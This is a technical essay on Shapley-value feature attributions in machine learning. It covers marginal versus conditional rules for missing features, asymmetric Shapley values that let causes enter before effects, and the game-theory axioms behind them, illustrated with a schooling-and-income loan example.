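# Asymmetric Shapley Values and the Limits of Explaining AI Decisions After the Fact

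## How Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs

Shapley values are a method for explaining a single output of a predictive model. The model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a score, such as an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. To explain why an applicant received her score, the method assigns each feature a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between her score and the model's average score.

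Researchers call an explanation of this form a feature attribution. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the idea with a passenger on the Titanic. The starting probability of survival in the data is 32%, and a simple statistical model predicts a 67% chance for this passenger. Being female accounts for all of the rise. Travelling third class lowers the estimate, and being an adult lowers it slightly further.

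### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The Titanic model is a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another within each outcome. The logarithm of its formula is a sum with one term per feature, so the formula itself shows how each feature contributes to a prediction. Anyone can follow a decision tree's branches from the first question to the final answer. A separate explanation method adds little for models this simple. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

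Nobody can read a deep neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees that way. People who use such models rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Lundberg and Lee treat every such explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The second model can misdescribe the first. A readable model avoids this risk because it serves as its own explanation, which is a large part of the case for using only readable models where the stakes are high. However, the most accurate models for large data sets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that if an explanation method works for only one type of model, an organisation that switches to a better model of another type must also switch methods, and its staff must learn the new one. Shapley values avoid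 this problem because they are model-agnostic, meaning that the method needs only to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs.

They are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all cases, as the coefficients of a linear model do. A complex model rarely has so short a summary, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) observes that the relationships are easier to describe for a single case. Local scores can then be combined into global ones. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, explain the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each case, then average the results for each feature. These averages add up to the accuracy the model reaches when it draws its answers at random from its own predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy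 it reaches when it draws the answer for each case from the probabilities it predicted for a randomly chosen case.

### A case with two features

Take a model that receives two features, schooling and income, both measured from their averages, so that zero means average. Schooling influences income:

income = 0.8 × schooling + noise

The noise has mean zero and is independent of schooling. The model's score depends on income alone:

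score = 10 × income

An applicant with schooling 1 and income 1.5 has a score of 15. The average score is 0, so Shapley values divide 15 points between the two features.

To do that one has to know what the model would return if it had only some of her data. A coalition is the set of features whose values count as known at one step of the calculation, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in coalition S are known. For this applicant:

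- v(none) = 0
- v(schooling) = 8
- v(income) = 15
- v(both) = 15

The 8 is ten times 0.8, the expected income for someone with her schooling. Other ways of handling a missing feature give different numbers, but this example uses these four.

Scoring features by removing each in turn and measuring how far the output falls can miss contributions when features carry overlapping information. Without schooling the score stays at 15, so schooling gets 0. Without income it drops to 8, so income gets 7. The other 8 points are left unassigned because schooling and income can each partly substitute for the other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a starker example, the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. The answer is still certain when either input alone is hidden, so removing inputs one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

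The Shapley value gets round this by building the coalition up from nothing and doing so in every possible order. A feature's contribution in one order is the amount by which v rises (or falls) when that feature enters. With two features there are two orders:

| Order of entry | Schooling adds | Income adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schooling, then income | 8 − 0 = 8 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
| Income, then schooling | 15 − 15 = 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
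| Average | 4 | 11 |

So schooling receives 4 points and income 11. In the "1 OR 1" case, if all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the expected answer is ¾ before either input is known. Whichever input enters first raises it by ¼ and the second adds nothing, so each receives ⅛ when averaged over both orders.

For n features, write N for the full set, π for an order of entry and Pre(i, π) for the features that enter before feature i in that order. The Shapley value of feature i is

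φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders π of [ v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) ]

The n features can enter in n! orders, and the factor 1/n! weights each order equally. This equal weighting makes it the symmetric Shapley value. Many orders place the same coalition before feature i, so one can instead sum over the coalitions S that exclude i, weighting each by |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. The numerator is the number of ways to arrange the features before i times the number of ways to arrange those after it. With three features, each coalition size (zero, one or two) gets a third of the total weight.

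### The four axioms

The justification for averaging over orders is a theorem in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players should share what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley wrote down conditions that a division should meet and proved that exactly one division meets them. Frye and colleagues use a version with four conditions.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole: Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅). For a prediction, the scores sum to the model's output for this person minus its average output. In the example, 4 + 11 = 15 − 0. This holds because each row of the table goes from v(none) to v(both) in steps, so the steps add up to 15 whatever order the inputs are added in.

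Linearity means that φ(αu + βv) = αφ(u) + βφ(v) for value functions u and v and constants α and β. If a lender averages the outputs of two models, the applicant's Shapley values for the combined score are the averages of her values for the two models. Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies her Shapley values by the same constant, so a score of 20 × income would give her values of 8 and 22.

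Nullity requires that φᵢ = 0 for any feature i that never makes a difference, meaning that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i. It doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores receives nothing, though people often describe it that way. In the example, the model ignores schooling, yet schooling gets 4 points. This violates no axiom, because nullity is a condition on v, and v(schooling) differs from v(none). Knowing the applicant's schooling changes the score one should expect her to get. Whether an explanation should credit schooling for that depends on the choice of v, which the axioms don't settle.

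Symmetry requires that inputs with equal contributions get equal credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Suppose a data set records a person's height twice, in centimetres and in inches. Both columns contain the same information, so each gets half of the credit for height.

These conditions began as claims about fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the Shapley value as an answer to a normative question, on the principle that players who contribute more to their groups should be paid more. That argument is weaker for features, because a feature is not treated unfairly when it gets less credit than another that contributes as much. Efficiency is still useful to someone reading an explanation, since it ensures that no part of the score goes unexplained. Symmetry is harder to justify by its usefulness. When two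 features carry the same information, splitting the credit evenly is a convention, and a reader who knows that one of them produced the other may prefer to divide it differently. Frye and colleagues give up only the symmetry axiom, so that causes can enter before their effects.

The theorem guarantees a unique division only for a given value function v. Two analysts who fill in missing features differently will have different value functions, so they can arrive at different Shapley explanations of the same prediction by the same model, each unique for its own value function.

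### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley proposed the value in 1953. Its first uses in statistics were close to its original purpose. Shapley regression values divide importance among the correlated inputs of a linear model, and require the analyst to refit the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also retrained their classifier for each subset in 2009, but in their 2010 paper they instead averaged the trained model's output over values of the missing features. They also estimated the Shapley values from a sample of feature orders, since going through every subset soon becomes impossible as features are added. Their paper *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* followed in 2014.

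The name most people now know is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their starting point was that six existing methods produce explanations of the same form,

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked which explanations of this form have three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals the model's output when all of the person's features are present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its score does not go down. Lundberg and Lee showed, building on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, that only Shapley values have all three.

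One of the six methods was LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the original model's behaviour around that one case. LIME's designers chose the weight of each altered input in the fit by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights can produce explanations that violate local accuracy, consistency or both, and derived weights that make the fit return Shapley values. The applicant's case is small enough to check by hand. Her explanation has to give 0 with no features and 15 with both, so if schooling gets φ, income gets 15 − φ. The explanation gives φ for schooling alone, where the true value is 8, and 15 − φ for income alone, where it is 15. The squared errors are therefore (φ − 8)² and φ². The two coalitions count equally, so we can add the errors, and the sum is smallest at φ = 4, which is schooling's Shapley value.

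The Shapley values of 4 and 11 give the exact total for schooling and income together, but each is off by 4 points for its feature alone. Two numbers that are only added together cannot show that the features overlap, and these values are the best compromise available.

In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using Shapley values to explain predictions, and say that the approach became widely known only after Lundberg and Lee's paper. They call the Shapley framework the most prominent one in explainable machine learning, and the Python library shap the most popular software for it. This is their judgement rather than a count of users, but they develop a different package and criticise how most existing software, including shap, handles correlated features, so they have little reason to exaggerate shap's reach.

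### The vocabulary of cause and effect

The calculation in the example did not use the fact that schooling influences income and not the reverse. A causal graph represents such facts as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without loops. Here it has a single arrow, from schooling to income. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, as parental wealth may be of a child's schooling and later income. A mediator lies on the path from one variable to another, as occupation does if schooling raises income by opening up better-paid jobs. A collider is a common effect of two variables, such as membership in a club that admits people based on both schooling and income.

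The symmetric formula uses none of these. Suppose the arrow in the example ran the other way, because people with more money bought more schooling, but the data showed the same pattern of schooling and income. If v depends only on that pattern and the model, all four coalition values would stay the same, and the applicant would again get Shapley values of 4 and 11.

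## What the model is given when a feature is left out

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so treating the applicant's income as unknown means choosing which incomes to put in its place. The value v(schooling) = 8 came from one rule for choosing them. Another rule, which most software uses, gives v(schooling) = 0 and changes her Shapley values from 4 and 11 to 0 and 15.

### Rules for filling in missing features

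Let S be the coalition, R the remaining features and f the model. Write xₛ for the applicant's own values of the features in S, and Xᵣ for another person's values of the features in R. The marginal value function draws that other person at random from the whole data set:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

E stands for the average over many draws. In each draw, a program keeps the applicant's known values, copies the missing ones from another person, and runs the model on the combination.

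The conditional value function draws only from people who share the applicant's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

If the features are independent, both rules give the same answer, because the remaining features have the same distribution among people who match the applicant as among everyone else. When features are related, the conditional rule is also harder to apply, because the data may contain nobody who matches exactly and the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the remaining features.

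For the applicant with schooling 1 and income 1.5, the rules differ in a single coalition value:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(schooling) | 10 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| v(income) | 15 | 15 |
| v(both) | 15 | 15 |
| Shapley value of schooling | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value of income | 15 | 11 |

The conditional column holds the values used so far. The marginal rule gives v(schooling) = 0 because it combines her schooling with everybody's incomes, which average zero. Bucur gives the general result in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. If expected income is α × schooling and the score is β × income, the conditional rule gives schooling a credit of ½ × αβ × schooling and gives income the rest of the score. Schooling's credit grows with α, the strength of its relationship with income, even though the model stays the same. The marginal rule gives income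 all the credit, whatever α is.

The names of these rules vary between papers. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". "Marginal" is the safer name because "interventional" also refers to a different rule that needs a causal graph of the features.

Another option is to fill every gap from one chosen reference case, called a baseline. If b is the baseline, then v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ). Compared with a person of average schooling and income, the applicant again gets 0 for schooling and 15 for income. Compared with someone who has the same schooling but an income of 2, and so a score of 20, she gets −5 for income. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful, though they accept that there is often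 no compelling choice. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with her own values for whatever she can't change, such as her age, so that only features within her power receive credit. Averaging the results over baselines drawn from the data gives the marginal Shapley values.

Drawing the missing values from the data still leaves a choice between copying them all from one person and taking each from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two yes/no features (coded 1 and 0) that always agree, with half the people at 1 on both. The model's average output is ½ if both values come from the same person, but ¼ if each is drawn separately. Its output for someone with 1 on both features is 1, so the amount to divide between the features is ½ in the first case and ¾ in the second.

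Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem can't be used to choose among these value functions. They also dispute Lundberg and Lee's claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley value. Adding features in one fixed order also satisfies all three properties but gives different scores, so the symmetry axiom has to be assumed separately. In their counterexample, which multiplies three features, the last feature added gets almost all the credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each a third.

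### A shortcut that became a rival definition

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with the conditional rule, but they assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable. Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's estimation method therefore computes the marginal version.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to remove the assumption that features are independent. They think v(S) should resemble the model's prediction for a person given only the features in S. The conditional expectation estimates that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. For people with schooling 1, the conditional expectation is 8, and a guess of 0 would be 8 points too low on average. In their simulations of a linear model with three equally correlated features, the original method worked well when the features were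 independent, but all of their alternatives were more accurate once the correlation passed 0.05.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) concluded instead that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the output, and this is the only causal relationship one needs to know. To find the effect of the schooling field, one sets it to 1 and leaves the other fields as they were. Entering a number in that field doesn't change anyone's income, so the incomes should come from the whole data set, which is the marginal rule. Because this intervenes only on the model's inputs, it doesn't describe what would happen if the applicant really had more schooling.

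Janzing and colleagues' simplest case is a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. Each feature is 0 or 1, the two always match, and both values are equally common. For a person with 1 on both features, the model's output is ½ above average. The marginal rule gives all of that ½ to the first feature, while the conditional rule gives ¼ to each. Janzing and colleagues think an explanation shouldn't credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output.

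They also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. The marginal values came much closer to this truth, but it is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues similarly used exact conditional Shapley values as their truth. Both sets of simulations measure how far an estimate falls from one side's definition, so neither can show which definition is better.

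### Inputs that describe nobody

Copying values from other people can produce combinations that no person has. In the census data that Frye and colleagues used to test asymmetric Shapley values, the marginal rule can pair the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Nothing in training ensures that a model's outputs for such inputs are sensible, but those outputs still go into the average.

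In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how often this produces a wrong explanation. They generated sets of 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to those five features. The marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. The conditional values failed far less often.

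The splicing caused the errors, because filling in an outlier's missing features from another case often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and creates new outliers. In this experiment the detector was arguably right about these new points, since mixed readings are unusual. The marginal average gave too much weight to cases that rarely occur. A neural network could add another problem, because its outputs may be erratic far from the training data.

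Impossible inputs also make it possible for a model's owner to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched only the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. Other features, such as "husband", can stand in for sex, so a model can ignore the sex field and still treat men and women differently. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

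Conditional values depend only on a model's outputs for people who could exist. If income were exactly 0.8 × schooling, a lender that scores 10 × income and a lender that scores 8 × schooling would give any one person the same score. For someone with schooling 1 and income 0.8, the conditional rule gives each feature 4 points under either lender's model. The marginal rule gives all 8 points to whichever feature the lender's model uses.

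### Credit for features the model never reads

Sundararajan and Najmi are also concerned with fairness, but they worry about the opposite mistake. A lender may leave a feature out of its model because it is required to. If a conditional explanation still gives that feature a large score, people may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In practice, conditional explanations often give scores to features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave scores to the other seven as well. They propose an axiom, Dummy, which requires that any feature the model ignores get a score of zero. Unlike nullity, Dummy is a condition on the model itself. Marginal and baseline values satisfy it, but conditional values don't.

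The two complaints about fairness are compatible because they concern different questions. The conditional score misleads an auditor checking whether the sex field affects the output, and the marginal score misleads one checking whether the model's outputs vary with sex by any route.

Crediting unused features also makes the scores depend on which unused features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then explained it with and without body mass index, which the model did not use. Under the conditional rule, body mass index received credit when they included it, and the other features became less important. Similarly, the loan applicant's income gets 15 points when it is the only feature listed, but 11 when schooling is added, though the model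 and the applicant are the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect reliance on a sensitive feature that the developers left out, but they note that a simple check of correlations could also find the features that stand in for it.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general, and that an analyst has to decide whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They give an experiment for each choice.

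The researchers used records from the lending site LendingClub to fit a logistic regression predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log odds from resetting it to the average. The experiment does show that conditional scores can lead an applicant to change a field the model never uses. It doesn't show whether she could change one fact about her life without changing others, as the resetting assumes.

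One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random. The researchers fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. A biologist looking for genes to test would want to see the dropped genes too, because the choice among them may be arbitrary. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. But the marginal ranking did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The advantage of conditional values in this experiment therefore came partly from the use of a lasso.

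Conditional values divide up the model's output, so they are "true to the data" in the sense of describing the real outcome only when the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model the conditional v(S) equals the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. They checked this on survey data, using ten yes/no questions about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those models. These values agreed with the full model's conditional values but not with its marginal values.

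*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) rejects both options. It argues that Shapley explanations generally fail to serve their purpose because the game-theoretic problem they solve doesn't match what people use them for. It advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful in its proper context. The two positions overlap, since both require users to know what the numbers mean before relying on them.

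In 2025 Jullum and colleagues found that almost all of the other software packages they surveyed compute only marginal values. A Shapley chart today therefore probably shows marginal values, even if the accompanying text defines them with the conditional formula. Jullum and colleagues consider marginal values misleading when features are strongly dependent, but Jullum was among those who first proposed the conditional corrections, so this is one side's view.

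### The question each rule answers

Marginal values describe how the model uses its inputs. They measure how the score changes when some fields hold the applicant's numbers and the rest hold other people's. Schooling gets 0 because changing that field never changes the score. This is the right measure for a developer looking for a bug, or for anyone who needs to know whether the model uses a particular field.

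Conditional values measure how much learning a fact about the applicant changes the score we should expect her to get. A comparison with a baseline explains only why her score differs from that of one particular person. What would happen to her score if she went back to school is a separate question, because the answer depends on how schooling affects income in the world.

In the schooling example, the order of entry matters only under the conditional rule. Under the marginal rule, schooling adds 0 and income adds 15 whichever enters first. Frye and colleagues use the conditional rule for asymmetric Shapley values because, they argue, an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can take account of causes.

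## Asymmetric Shapley values: letting causes enter before effects

The applicant's Shapley values, 4 for schooling and 11 for income, are averages over the two orders in which the features can enter. If schooling enters first, it gets 8 and income gets 7. If income enters first, schooling gets 0 and income gets 15. The symmetric formula weights both orders equally, although schooling influences income and not the reverse. Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed letting someone who knows this weight the orders unequally. An asymmetric Shapley value (ASV) is a weighted average of a feature's contributions across the orders, usually with weight only on those in which causes enter before their effects.

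### The argument against symmetry

The symmetry axiom applies when two features contribute equally to every coalition. Frye and colleagues show that, under the conditional rule, two such features carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else one already knows. This is trivially true when neither feature is related to the output, but the nullity axiom already gives both zero in that case. Frye and colleagues consider it more common for the two features to correspond one to one, so that anyone who knows one can work out the other.

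Take again the case in which income is exactly 0.8 × schooling. An applicant with schooling 1 scores 8, and symmetry gives each feature 4 points. But her schooling produced her income, and Frye and colleagues think one might want to give all the credit to the cause. Letting schooling enter first does this, giving schooling 8 points and income 0. They also like this explanation because it is sparser, concentrating in one feature the information that the symmetric explanation spreads over two.

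Frye and colleagues claim only that one "might want" this, and their caution is justified, because nothing in the model or the data shows that the cause deserves the credit. If the lender's model uses only income, a score of 0 for income would be a strange description of the lender's software. The argument also doesn't apply to a height recorded in both centimetres and inches, because neither column causes the other. It does show that symmetry rules out an explanation that some people have good reason to want, which is all Frye and colleagues need to argue that the axiom should be optional.

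### Weights on the orders

Give each order of entry π a weight w(π). The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) × [ v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) ]

where Pre(i, π) again stands for the features that enter before i. If every order has the weight 1/n!, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

Of the four axioms, only symmetry depends on the weights being equal. Efficiency and nullity hold in each order, so they also hold in any weighted average of orders. Linearity holds for any weights because each contribution is a difference between two values of v.

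Frye and colleagues propose two ways to set the weights from causal knowledge. Both use the notion of an ancestor, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, define through the causal graph: X is an ancestor of Y if a path of arrows leads from X to Y. The distal approach gives equal weight to every order in which all known ancestors enter before their descendants, and no weight to the other orders. The proximate approach does the same with the orders in which descendants enter before their ancestors. With only two features, each approach leaves a single order:

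| | Weight on schooling first | Schooling | Income | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distal | 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Symmetric | ½ | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Proximate | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If the weight on "schooling first" is w, schooling gets 8w points and income gets 15 − 8w.

In the distal row, schooling's 8 points are the rise in her expected score when one learns only her schooling. Income's 7 points are the further rise when one also learns her income. She earns 1.5, while people with her schooling earn 0.8 on average, and ten times the difference is 7. Income therefore gets credit only for the part that her schooling didn't predict, which can be negative. An applicant with the same schooling and an income of 0.5 has a score of 5. The distal order splits this into 8 for schooling and −3 for income, because she earns less than her schooling would suggest. This applicant's symmetric values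 are 4 for schooling and 1 for income, both positive, so they don't show the shortfall.

In the proximate row, schooling gets credit for what it adds once her income is known, which is zero because the model uses only income.

### How much causal knowledge the method needs

Data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features, and Frye and colleagues consider it exceedingly rare to know the full causal model behind them. They designed ASVs so that an analyst can use whatever causal relations she does know. Each known relation removes some feature orders from the average.

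Four features, say age, schooling, income and postcode, can enter in 24 orders. If the analyst knows only that schooling influences income, 12 orders remain. If she knows only that age influences the other three, 6 remain. If she knows both facts, 3 remain, and a complete causal ranking leaves one. Without any causal knowledge, all 24 orders have equal weight, and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues describe a continuum from symmetric Shapley values to full causal inference. In their census experiment, they required only that four background features, such as age and sex, enter before the other eight, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders.

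A complete causal graph doesn't always put all the features in a single order. If schooling influences both income and postcode, and neither of those influences the other, income and postcode can enter in either order.

Weighting the remaining orders equally is also a choice, and it can have side effects. Suppose the features are schooling, income and postcode, and the analyst knows only that schooling influences income. Three orders remain, with postcode first, in the middle or last. Postcode now enters before income in two of the three orders, up from half of the original six, even though the analyst knows nothing about how postcode and income are related. She could avoid this by splitting the weight equally between the order with postcode first and the order with postcode last, which the three axioms also permit.

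Mistaken causal knowledge is harder to notice than missing knowledge. If income really influenced schooling, the distal order would put income first, and the applicant's values would be 0 and 15 instead of 8 and 7. The coalition values and the total of 15 would be the same in both cases, so the analyst couldn't tell from the output that they had drawn the arrow the wrong way. Frye and colleagues advise using a causal relation only after a domain expert has verified it.

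### When entering first brings less credit

The argument against symmetry is about features that duplicate each other. But dropping the axiom also changes the values of schooling and income in the original example, where the axiom doesn't seem to apply because v(schooling) is 8 and v(income) is 15.

Splitting the applicant's value function into parts shows why. One part is worth 8 points and counts whenever schooling is in the coalition. Another is worth 15 and counts whenever income is. The third counts only when both are, and it is worth −8 because income already contains much of the information schooling provides about the score. Together, the parts reproduce all four coalition values. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends, and *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) reviews their uses.

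Efficiency and nullity give each feature the part that belongs to it alone, which is 8 for schooling and 15 for income. The two features have identical roles in the remaining overlap of −8, so symmetry assigns −4 to each. Linearity lets us add the parts, giving 4 for schooling and 11 for income. In a single order of entry, however, the feature that enters last receives the entire overlap. The distal order assigns the −8 to income, and the proximate order assigns it to schooling.

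Entering first increases schooling's credit only because the shared part is negative. When features reinforce each other, the shared part is positive and goes to the feature that enters later. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for people who have both a degree and a job, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the population has a degree, and 60% of people with degrees have a job, compared with 40% of people without degrees. The average output is therefore 0.3. For an applicant with both, learning about either the degree or the job alone raises the expected output to 0.6.

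The symmetric values are 0.35 each. The distal order gives 0.3 to the degree and 0.4 to the job. The degree makes a job more likely, yet it gets less credit when it enters first. The symmetry axiom applies directly here because the two features contribute equally to every coalition, even though they are far from duplicates. The distal order favours causes only when their effects mostly repeat information that the causes already provide.

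### Why the order needs the conditional rule

All of these examples fill in missing features with the conditional rule. Under the marginal rule, there is a large class of models for which the order makes no difference at all. These are the additive models, which include linear regression:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

When feature i enters the coalition, its own term changes from its average over the data set to its value for the applicant. The other terms stay as they were, because the marginal rule fills in the missing features without looking at the known ones. The contribution is therefore

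gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

regardless of which features entered earlier. Any weights that sum to 1 return this same number. The applicant's marginal values of 0 and 15 are an instance, and a perfect causal graph of schooling and income would not change them.

Under the conditional rule, a feature that enters also changes the estimates of the features still missing. Her schooling raises the estimate of her income, and whichever of the two enters first gets the credit for that.

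The order can matter under the marginal rule if the model multiplies features, because the effect of one feature then depends on the value of another. But these differences come from the model's arithmetic. The marginal v(schooling) would still use everyone's incomes and would be the same if schooling had no effect on income, so weights that favour causes would not make the attributions reflect that effect.

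Schooling already gets credit under the conditional rule, even though the model never uses it, and the distal order raises that credit from 4 points to 8. This is deliberate, because ASVs are meant to reflect causal relations among the features in the world. Frye and colleagues contrast this aim with that of Janzing and colleagues, who considered only how the model's inputs cause its output.

### An older idea in game theory

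Frye and colleagues introduced unequal weights to model explanation, but game theorists had already studied them for decades. According to Dehez, Shapley himself considered unequal treatment of otherwise equal players in his 1953 paper. He gave each player a weight to represent differences that the game leaves out, and the players in a coalition share its dividend in proportion to their weights. If schooling has weight 1 and income has weight 3, schooling gets 2 points of the overlap and income gets 6, which brings their totals to 6 and 9.

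These weights can mislead people who read them as measures of importance. Guillermo Owen discovered in 1968 that a player's payoff can fall when the player's weight rises, as Dehez notes. This happens in the schooling example, again because the overlap is negative. Schooling gets its largest payoff with a weight of zero, which amounts to entering first.

Asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) are part of a more general theory of random orders. Later work builds on Weber's (1988) chapter *Probabilistic values for games*, which shares its title with a working paper by Dubey and Weber (1977). A probabilistic value pays each player an average of the contributions it would make to different coalitions, weighted by probabilities fixed in advance. Each player may have its own probabilities, so the payments need not add up to the amount available. If they always do, the rule is called a quasi-value. A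 random-order value pays each player its expected contribution when the order of players is drawn from a given probability distribution, which can be any distribution over orders. Weber proved that the quasi-values and the random-order values are the same rules. An ASV is one of these rules, with features as the players.

The randomness can also come from arrival times. In *Value theory without symmetry* (2000), players arrive independently at random moments between 0 and 1, and each receives its expected contribution to those already present. If schooling always arrived before ½ and income always after, the order would be distal.

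Frye and colleagues acknowledge this ancestry but wrongly credit Monderer and Samet (2002), in *Variations on the Shapley value*, with relaxing symmetry first. That chapter is a survey published 14 years after Weber's. Frye and colleagues probably swapped the two references.

The distal weights have a closer precedent. In 1992 Faigle and Kern studied games with precedence constraints, in which some players can join only after certain others, and averaged the players' contributions over the orders that remain possible. The distal approach averages in the same way, but the coalitions it leaves out are not impossible, as they are in Faigle and Kern's games. In the schooling example, someone can know the applicant's income without knowing her schooling, and that coalition has a value of 15. The distal order excludes it because the analyst has chosen to start from the cause.

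Dehez describes another way to favour predecessors, proposed by van den Brink, van der Laan and Vasil'ev. It requires a player's share of every common dividend to be at least as large as that of any player it precedes. For the applicant with a degree and a job, this would give the degree at least 0.35, compared with 0.3 under the distal order.

### Whether the axioms single out these values

Frye and colleagues write that ASVs "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and nullity. They must mean that the rules satisfying these axioms are exactly the ASVs, since the axioms don't determine a single explanation. Attributions of 8 and 7 satisfy all three, and so do attributions of 0 and 15. Even on this reading, the claim is not quite true.

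If "schooling first" has a weight of 2 and "income first" has a weight of −1, the weights sum to 1. Schooling gets 2 × 8 − 1 × 0 = 16 points, and income gets 2 × 7 − 1 × 15 = −1. The total is still 15, a feature that never makes a difference would still get 0, and the values are still linear in v, so all three axioms hold. But no ASV gives this result, because Frye and colleagues define the weights as probabilities, which can't be negative.

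Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, proved which conditions rule out negative weights. Her theorem applies to games with at least three players and to rules that base a player's payment only on that player's own contributions, as every linear rule that satisfies nullity does. If a rule of this kind is also efficient and continuous, it must be a weighted average over orders, with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. Adding monotonicity makes the weights non-negative. Monotonicity requires that a player's payment not fall when coalitions that include the player become more valuable and all others stay the same. The weights 2 and −1 violate this because raising v(income) from 15 to 16 would lower income's score from −1 to −2.

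Weber's theorem contains a similar condition. Khmelnitskaya explains that Weber replaced symmetry with a version of monotonicity that other authors call positivity. Under positivity, if adding a player never lowers a coalition's value, no player may receive a negative amount. *Some properties for probabilistic and multinomial (probabilistic) values* includes positivity among the axioms for Weber's probabilistic values, and Thisse and Billot, in *How to share when context matters*, add it to efficiency, nullity and additivity to obtain the random-order values. Dehez (2026), in *Comment on "How to share when context matters"*, reports errors in Thisse and Billot's article, but Khmelnitskaya's proof doesn't depend on that article.

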